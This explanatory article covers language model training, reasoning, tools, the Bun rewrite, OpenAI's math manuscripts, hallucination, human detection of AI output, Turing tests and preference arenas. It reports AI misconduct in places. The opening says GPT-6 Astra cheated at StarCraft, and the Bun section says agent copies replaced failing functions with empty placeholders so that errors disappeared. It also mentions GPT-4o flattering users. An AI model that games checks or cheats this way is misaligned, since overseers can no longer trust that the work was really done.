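Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that after the reversal, Astra beat the high-level programs and had only one opponent left, a human-written program called Pluto. If so, more time helped Astra considerably, although the report gives no win rates. Astra seems to have done very badly against Pluto. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games to nil. Two hours later, he answered no.

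The models in StarSkirmish v0.2 had no internet access, so they couldn't download Stardust during the test. But Stardust's source code is public, and the models may have been trained on it.

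## How language models write text, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

A language model writes articles, computer programs and mathematical proofs one token at a time. This process has hardly changed since 2020, but developers now train the models differently and connect them to other software.

### One token at a time

Software first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed list, which for GPT-3 has 50,257 entries. The model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i:

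p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user or developer chooses. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and at T = 1 the model gives "cup" 60%, "mug" 30% and "glass" 10%. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. The software then picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and one unlucky early token can affect everything after it.

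Training uses text that already exists, so the software can always look up the true next token. The training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(true token | all tokens before it)

If the model gives the true tokens of a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.00. Raising the last probability to 0.10 reduces the loss to 1.46. The loss falls quite predictably as developers use larger models and more data, a pattern known as a scaling law. But the loss only measures how well the model predicts text, so predicting a popular myth can lower it as much as predicting a fact.

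### Examples in the prompt

Web pages often contain repeated patterns, such as lists of English words with their French translations. A network that uses the first four pairs will predict the fifth much better than one that ignores them, so training to predict text also teaches networks to follow patterns. Brown and colleagues found that larger networks were much better at this. The examples in a prompt did not change GPT-3's parameters, so they had no effect on the next prompt.

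GPT-3 was still awkward to use because it continued text instead of answering it. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could respond with a list of similar requests, since that is a plausible continuation.

### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's solution was to train the model on people's judgements of its answers, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It has three steps:

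1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two answers scores of r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

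P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, that is 82%. During the last step, a penalty keeps the language model close to the version that imitated the contractors, as AlphaStar's training kept it close to human play. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, though it is unlikely to have contained more knowledge. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

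The main weakness of this method is that people don't always prefer the most accurate answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text and could process much longer texts than GPT-3. OpenAI did not disclose its size. The most famous claim about GPT-4 was that it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 298 out of 400. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, got 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 also got 298 without image input, so image input doesn't explain the improvement.

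The training data included a minority of the questions in OpenAI's exams. OpenAI therefore also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result. The later dispute was mostly about the people OpenAI compared GPT-4 with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, points out that the 90th percentile matches February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who take it in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than test takers in general. Martínez estimated GPT-4's position in other groups:

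| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | Below 69th percentile | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so GPT-4's percentile can change with the group even if its answers stay the same. Suppose its score of 298 is higher than those of 62% of first-time test takers and 98% of people repeating the exam. GPT-4 would then be at the 90th percentile in a group where 78% are repeating the exam, but at the 67th in a group where only 15% are.

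The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But February test takers are a poor basis for a claim about test takers in general, so "top 10%" was at least misleading. GPT-4's score was still high enough to pass in every state that used the exam. A more serious problem is the grading of the essays, which make up half the exam. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found flaws in the essay grading, so the score of 298 may be too high.

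Even a fair percentile would apply only to this exam. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, and GPT-3.5 scored 36. The contest has 25 questions worth six points each, with five options per question, so random guessing would average 30.

### Reasoning before the answer

A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token. For GPT-3, that is roughly 350 billion operations, or two per parameter. If the model has to answer a hard question immediately, it can use little more than that, but if it writes 1,000 tokens of working first, it can use about 1,000 times as much, and the later tokens can build on the earlier results.

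OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length in this way. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of each attempt more or less likely, depending on its advantage:

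advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

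Nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy, but software has to be able to check the answer. Checking is easy for a sum or a computer program and hard for a biography, which probably helps explain why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. In 2025, about two years after GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even in mathematics, though, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as good reasoning.

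### Tools

A language model can use other software by writing a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a program and its input. The harness runs the program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

The leading general models in autumn 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In McPheeters' StarCraft test, all three used tools to compile and test their programs.

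### Porting Bun in 11 days

A much larger programming project shows what a model can do with tools and close supervision. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage much of the memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so often caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes.

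In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

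At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. After fixing these, the copies worked through Bun's own tests, which could also check the Rust version because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner added the new code to the main version of Bun once it had passed every test on six platforms.

The copies needed close supervision. Early on, they interfered with one another's work through the software that tracks changes. Later, some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, which removed the errors without translating anything. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

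The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Claude produced 690 million tokens for about a million added lines, or roughly 680 tokens per line. A line of code usually takes about ten tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews and discarded attempts.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from a success story about Claude. Sumner's claim that three engineers would have needed about a year is only an estimate. The result was unusually easy to check, because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests made over a million checks. A vague request for a new product comes with no existing program or tests to check the result against.

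The translation still introduced 19 known errors, all of which Sumner says the team has fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true), but Rust leaves debug assertions out of the released program. One assertion contained a necessary step, which the released program then skipped.

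Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests are not enough. He asks why the old version had so many bugs if its tests could catch everything. He is right that passing tests doesn't prove the new code is free of bugs, and the 19 errors confirm it. But the tests are good evidence that the new version does mostly the same things as the old one. Kelley also admits that the project worked and that he hadn't thought the technology was ready. These admissions are more convincing because he is openly hostile to Sumner.

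There is some evidence from outside Anthropic too. Willison (2026) found signs in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was already running the Rust version. Prisma, a software company, found that the Rust version behaved better in its hosting service than the stable release it had tested, but said people still needed to review the translated code, particularly the parts where Rust's safety checks don't fully apply. By late August, Bun had released version 1.4 in Rust, which used less memory and started faster. The release also contained many other improvements, so these gains can't all be attributed to the translation.

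### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related mathematical results, produced largely by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

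Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (November 29, 2026). A sign error is very unlikely to survive such a check. But Lean checks only the formal version of a claim, which may differ from the claim in the manuscript. If a formal theorem accidentally applied only to even numbers that are also odd, Lean would accept a proof of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist. Mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and importance of each result, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out.

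The other results are less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate could be much higher because mathematicians hadn't checked them all. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

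Independent checking since then has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. As of October, the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings.

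Poor writing makes checking harder. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence that the result is wrong, since a chatbot can misjudge a proof, but it shows that mathematicians can't rely on one OpenAI model to confirm another's work.

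The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of the model's success rate. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers one of them, the published results cover about 9%. The success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower if some of the proofs are wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others see what it can't do. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself. If so, its results on those questions are weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that people choose.

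The Lean proofs are strong evidence that the model can produce many correct research-level proofs, if the formal statements match the claims. Confirming whether it has solved the most famous problems on the list requires checks that often take months or years.

### Invented facts and uneven reliability

Language models still sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces this partly to training on text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a little-known person's birthday that way. If the date appears only once in the training data, or not at all, the model may produce a plausible but wrong one.

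Many tests make the problem worse because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much this matters:

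| Model (2025) | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini does slightly better if only correct answers are counted, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Both are small models from 2025, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the best models of late 2026 invent facts in ordinary use.

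Giving a model web search helps but doesn't solve the problem. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%. Sourcing was the most common cause, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as claims that the cited article didn't support.

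## Whether people can tell machine output from human work

One way to judge machine output is to mix it with human work and ask people which is which. How well they do depends on the length of the text, the choice of pictures and the instructions to the model, and the same percentage can mean different things in different experiments.

### Accuracy, pass rate and chance

In the simplest experiments, people see one item at a time, such as a photo or a short article, and say whether a human or a machine made it. In other experiments, they see one item of each kind together and pick the one a human made.

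In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with one or two hidden partners. The two-party version has a single partner, either a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge talks to one of each and has to pick the person.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which the judge mistakes the machine for the human, and researchers can also calculate it for texts and pictures. When people choose between a human item and a machine one, guessing gives 50% on both measures. When they judge one item at a time, flipping a coin still gives 50%, but someone who always answers "human" gives every machine a pass rate of 100%.

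Some discussions of the Turing test count a machine as passing if it fools judges 30% of the time, because Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the criterion for his test.

### How 50% accuracy can hide a bias

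An accuracy of 50% seems to mean that people are torn between two answers. They may in fact lean strongly towards one of them. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed people recipes, half of them by GPT-3. Readers identified only 34% of the GPT-3 recipes as machine-written, and about 66% of all their answers were "human". For 100 recipes of each kind, that works out as follows:

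| | Answered "human" | Answered "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human recipes | 66 | 34 |
| 100 GPT-3 recipes | 66 | 34 |

The readers were right about 66 human recipes and 34 GPT-3 recipes, or 100 out of 200. Their accuracy was 50%, yet GPT-3's pass rate was 66%. If h is the share of human items that people call human, m is the share of machine items that they call human, and there are equally many of each:

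accuracy = 50% + (h − m) / 2

A reader's score depends only on the gap between h and m, so someone who calls every text human will score 50%, as will someone who calls every text machine-written. A study that used only machine-written recipes would mostly measure how suspicious its readers were.

### Short texts and ordinary readers

In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave about 80 people per model a quiz based on 25 headlines. Readers distinguished GPT-3's short news articles from human-written ones with 52% accuracy, excluding "I don't know" answers. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, which has 125 million parameters. It also varied widely between articles: 12% for a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church and 61% for one about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

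This was a developer's study of its own model, although software selected the texts so that nobody could pick the best ones. Independent researchers got much the same result. Clark and colleagues recruited 780 people online and gave each five stories, news articles or recipes of just over 100 words. Accuracy was 57.9% for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. The best of three kinds of brief training raised accuracy only to 55%. Readers commented on spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as on meaning, and they used the same features to justify opposite answers.

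Later studies of ordinary readers found similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short texts that introduced their supposed authors, and were right 50–52% of the time. Professionals can do somewhat better. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. If the excerpts were evenly split, their overall accuracy was about 60%, which is far too low to justify accusing a student of using AI.

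Readers did worse than guessing when asked to tell AI poems from human ones. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested 1,634 people who weren't poetry experts. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. Accuracy was 46.6% over 16,340 answers, which is too many answers for the shortfall from 50% to be luck.

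An accuracy reliably below 50% means that people notice a difference but misinterpret it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He could be right about the poems without contradicting the experiment, because non-experts' guesses about authorship are a poor measure of literary quality.

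### Readers who know the signs

All these results come from people with little practice at the task. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared such people with heavy users of language models. Each experiment used 30 human-written articles from American publications and 30 machine-written articles with the same titles, all under 1,000 words.

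Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57% of the GPT-4o articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five people who often used such models for writing identified 93% of the machine articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles across five experiments. They looked for words that models use often, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

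Five readers are enough to show that people can detect such articles, but not to show how common the skill is. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader first, then looked for four others with similar backgrounds.

Software detectors varied much more. On the same 300 articles, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 85% of the machine texts overall, but only 47% of those that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound more human.

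False accusations are the main danger of using AI detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers without AI. Of these, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Newer tools may be better, but even one that wrongly flags 2% of human work would flag about 20 of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves. Schnell also points out that a result such as "98% AI-generated" could mean either the probability that AI wrote the text or the share of the text that AI wrote.

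### Turing tests from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

In a conversation, the judge can ask questions, an advantage that a reader lacks. The best-known series of tests comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego. In their first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human 49.7% of the time when it used the best of several prompts, and they recognised real people as human 66% of the time.

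In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people for five-minute one-on-one conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50% of the time. To check that judges could spot a bad imitation, the study also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, and judges took it for a human 22% of the time.

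Judges in Jones and Bergen's study could tell GPT-4 from real people slightly better than by guessing, despite the paper's title. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, and this gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance. By the formula above, judges would be right 56.5% of the time with equal numbers of people and GPT-4s. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed because its 54% was not significantly different from 50%.

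The three-party design avoids this problem because every judge compares a machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used it in 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. These were the pass rates:

| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
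|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The minimal prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, writes mostly in fragments of under five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. GPT-4o was tested without the persona prompt, so its low score doesn't show that it would have failed with it.

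Judges also misread a difference when they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. The model passed because its messages fitted the judges' idea of a human better than real people's messages did.

### Newer tests of conversation

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had the model write its own role prompt from the instructions for human players, so its performance depended less on the researchers' skill at prompting.

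Each of 36 judges asked at least three questions and saw a person's answer next to the model's. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the result didn't differ significantly from chance, so it passed. But with so few games, the true accuracy of the judges who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. A machine can pass under such a rule more easily in a small study than in a large one.

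Imitating a particular person is harder to test. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one co-author's private messages to build a system that imitated that person. When the system and a friend each imitated the co-author, judges who knew the co-author picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the choice was between the system and the real co-author, they picked the co-author in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

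Machines seem to pass as human less easily in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged recorded dialogues were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when one speaker was a machine. A system that passes as human in short typed passages could therefore still be recognized as a machine on the telephone.

### Faces and photographs

Faces were among the first generated images to pass as real. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people faces one at a time, some real and some made by StyleGAN2, the 2019 generator by Karras and colleagues. Participants identified which were real with 48% accuracy. Another group of 219 people received tips and feedback after each answer, but reached only 59%. Such portraits show one familiar subject with little background, so a generator has few chances to make a mistake.

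Later studies cover more varied pictures:

| Study | Answers or people | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern University (2025) | Nearly 750,000 answers | Diffusion images and photos | 76% on AI images, 74% on photos |
| Microsoft (2025) | About 287,000 answers | Several generators and photos | 62% |
| Pavão (2025) | 165 people | Hand-picked difficult cases | 54% |

The Northwestern figures come from Kellogg Insight, the university's business school magazine. In the study, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of the people who saw at least ten pictures got at least nine of the first ten right. If everyone had a 75% chance of being right on each picture, only about 24% would have done that well. So some people were better than others, or some got easier pictures.

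*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 12,500 people who took a Microsoft quiz correctly identified images as real or AI-generated 62% of the time. Microsoft makes AI products and was developing its own detector. According to PC Gamer, the quiz used 350 real pictures and 700 from AI models. If each image was equally likely to appear, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%. If the quiz showed equal numbers of real and AI images, that person would have scored 50%, which would make the participants' 62% more impressive.

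News reports also mistook the share of correct answers, 62%, for the share of people who can recognize AI images. PetaPixel titled its article *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), but nearly everyone could have been right somewhat more often than wrong.

The lowest score, 54%, comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which used carefully selected, difficult pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. Northwestern's 75% was for different pictures, so the gap doesn't show that people got worse at the task. The title of Pavão's paper is too broad for an experiment with 120 hard cases.

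### Generated video

There is less evidence on video, and it is newer. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) had 87 people judge 18 real clips and 18 generated ones, one at a time. The clips showed historical scenes, film and media content, or nature. This independent study compared three ways of generating video: from text, by animating a picture, and by outpainting, which extends a video beyond its original frame.

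| Clips | Correct answers | Share called real |
|---|---|---|
| Animated pictures | 79% | 21% |
| Real video | 64% | 64% |
| Outpainted video | 49% | 51% |
| Video from text | 43% | 57% |

People called text-to-video clips real 57% of the time, compared with 64% for real footage. The 43% therefore doesn't mean that the generated clips were more convincing than real ones, because viewers also doubted about a third of the real clips. With equal numbers of real and text-to-video clips, the formula gives an accuracy of about 53%.

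Each method had only six clips, and the three generators (Google's Veo 3, Lightricks' LTX Video and Wan VACE) differ in quality, so the results can't show whether clips animated from a picture are inherently easier to detect or whether those six were worse.

Viewers can also use subject matter to guess which videos are generated. If most of the generated clips show dragons and most of the real ones show traffic, viewers can score well without looking at how anything moves. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each real video with a generated version of the same scene. The researchers took real clips from the Physics-IQ benchmark and gave Veo 3.1 the first frame and a description of each scene. No viewer saw both versions.

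### What "indistinguishable from human" leaves out

A claim that AI output is indistinguishable from human work should state the length of the output, as well as the reader and the prompt. Suppose a reader is right about 55% of 100-word passages. If each passage gave independent evidence, a majority vote over the 25 passages of a 2,500-word essay would be right about 69% of the time, and a vote over 101 passages about 84%. The gain would be smaller with real text, because its passages share the same style and mistakes. Still, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) found that accuracy varied greatly with length. Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 articles are a counterexample, as readers did no better with the longer ones.

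The selection of examples matters just as much. If one in ten of a generator's pictures looks real, a user can make 50 and keep the best five. A test of all 50 would show that the generator usually fails, but a test of only those five would suggest that people can't spot its work. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) screened generated videos for realism, then tested 58 real and generated clips on 100 people and kept 42 of the clips. This is reasonable in a study of what people would share online, since someone trying to deceive people would also choose the best clip. But people's accuracy on selected clips is a poor measure of a generator's average quality.

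The result also depends on who is judging and whether they can ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who only read transcripts of earlier Turing tests took GPT-4 for a human more often than they did real people. Machine judges have improved since. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models had to identify which of two dialogues was between humans, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. A conversation that fools a person may therefore still contain enough clues for a model to tell that a machine took part.

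### Intelligence or imitation

Turing argued that if a machine can imitate people on almost any subject, we have no good grounds for calling only the people intelligent. A judge can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer, so the test is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. Jones and Bergen add that a machine can't win a three-party test by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person each time. Segersven and Henttonen argue that fluent conversation takes more competence than critics admit, because it requires unspoken knowledge of how a community talks.

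Judges chose ELIZA over a real person in 23% of the 2025 games, which gives some support to the objection that people are poor judges of intelligence and readily see a mind in a simple program. But many chose it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. These judges were reasoning from an outdated idea of how chatbots behave.

The judges' behaviour is better evidence that the test doesn't measure intelligence. In the 2025 study, they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. They most often cited writing style as the reason for a verdict. Judges were often right to take a partner's not knowing something as a sign of a human, so a machine that answered every question well would probably have failed.

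GPT-4.5's pass rate doubled when it was given a persona and instructed to seem less knowledgeable, which also suggests that judges relied on tone. This weakens the argument that tricks can't be enough to pass. If judges decide mainly by tone, a machine with the right tone can beat real people who write too formally. The median game had eight messages, so judges had little time to test anything deeper. The results are weak evidence about GPT-4.5's intelligence, though they are strong evidence that it could pass for a person in a short chat with a stranger.

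Some philosophers argue that no amount of behaviour could prove intelligence, because intelligence depends on the right inner workings. A longer or stricter Turing test could show whether a machine can pass as human for a week, or with an expert who is paid for being right, but it wouldn't settle that dispute.

### Why the results expire

Detection studies go out of date when models improve. One of Russell and colleagues' expert readers caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude's, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, which came out during the study. The reader caught none of the articles o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human, having relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four experts still did well, so the articles still contained detectable signs of machine writing. Roca and colleagues expected their 62% figure to overestimate people's ability by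 the time they published it, because newer generators were more realistic.

The results also go out of date because people's expectations of machines change. In 2021, a reader in Clark and colleagues' study wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar, but by 2025 judges were citing a typo as evidence that a writer was human. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on language, most often on colloquial words, were wrong more often than right, while questions aimed at known weaknesses of AI worked better. As more people learn that a model can leave out commas on request, informal writing will lose its value as a clue, and persona prompts that depend on it should work less well.

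Experience with AI text helps more with some detection tasks than others. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who often used chatbots, while the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study were excellent at recognizing AI-written articles. A person who edits AI text every day can spot its patterns in a long article, but few of them appear in a five-minute chat in slang.

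Growing suspicion can lower a machine's pass rate without making judges better at detection. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges thought real people were human 67% of the time and GPT-4 was human 54% of the time. If judges became warier and these figures fell to 53% and 40%, GPT-4 would seem to have got worse. But the judges' accuracy on an even mix of the two would still be 56.5%, because their rejections of real people would rise by the same amount.

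Retesting an old system helps separate these effects. ELIZA's pass rate was 22% in 2023 and 2024 and 23% in 2025, even though the players and the design changed. That makes it unlikely that GPT-4.5 did so well just because judges had become careless. But ELIZA is too easy to spot to show whether people have learned to recognize text from modern models. To find that out, researchers would need to test GPT-4.5 on new judges every year, using its 2025 prompt.

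## How preference votes rank models

Preference arenas are sites where visitors compare two anonymous outputs and vote for the better one, rather than judging whether a machine made something, as they would in a detection test. The sites turn these votes into a ranking. Companies now advertise their places in these rankings, as in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

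### From one vote to a rating

The best-known site, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its original design. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains, a visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor then chooses A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers. Image and video arenas use the same kind of blind comparison.

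If the two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula that reward models use, on a different scale. The Elo system, which comes from chess, adjusts both ratings after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in rating. If K is 4 and a model has a 62% chance of winning, it gains about 1.5 points for a win and loses about 2.5 for a loss. Its opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

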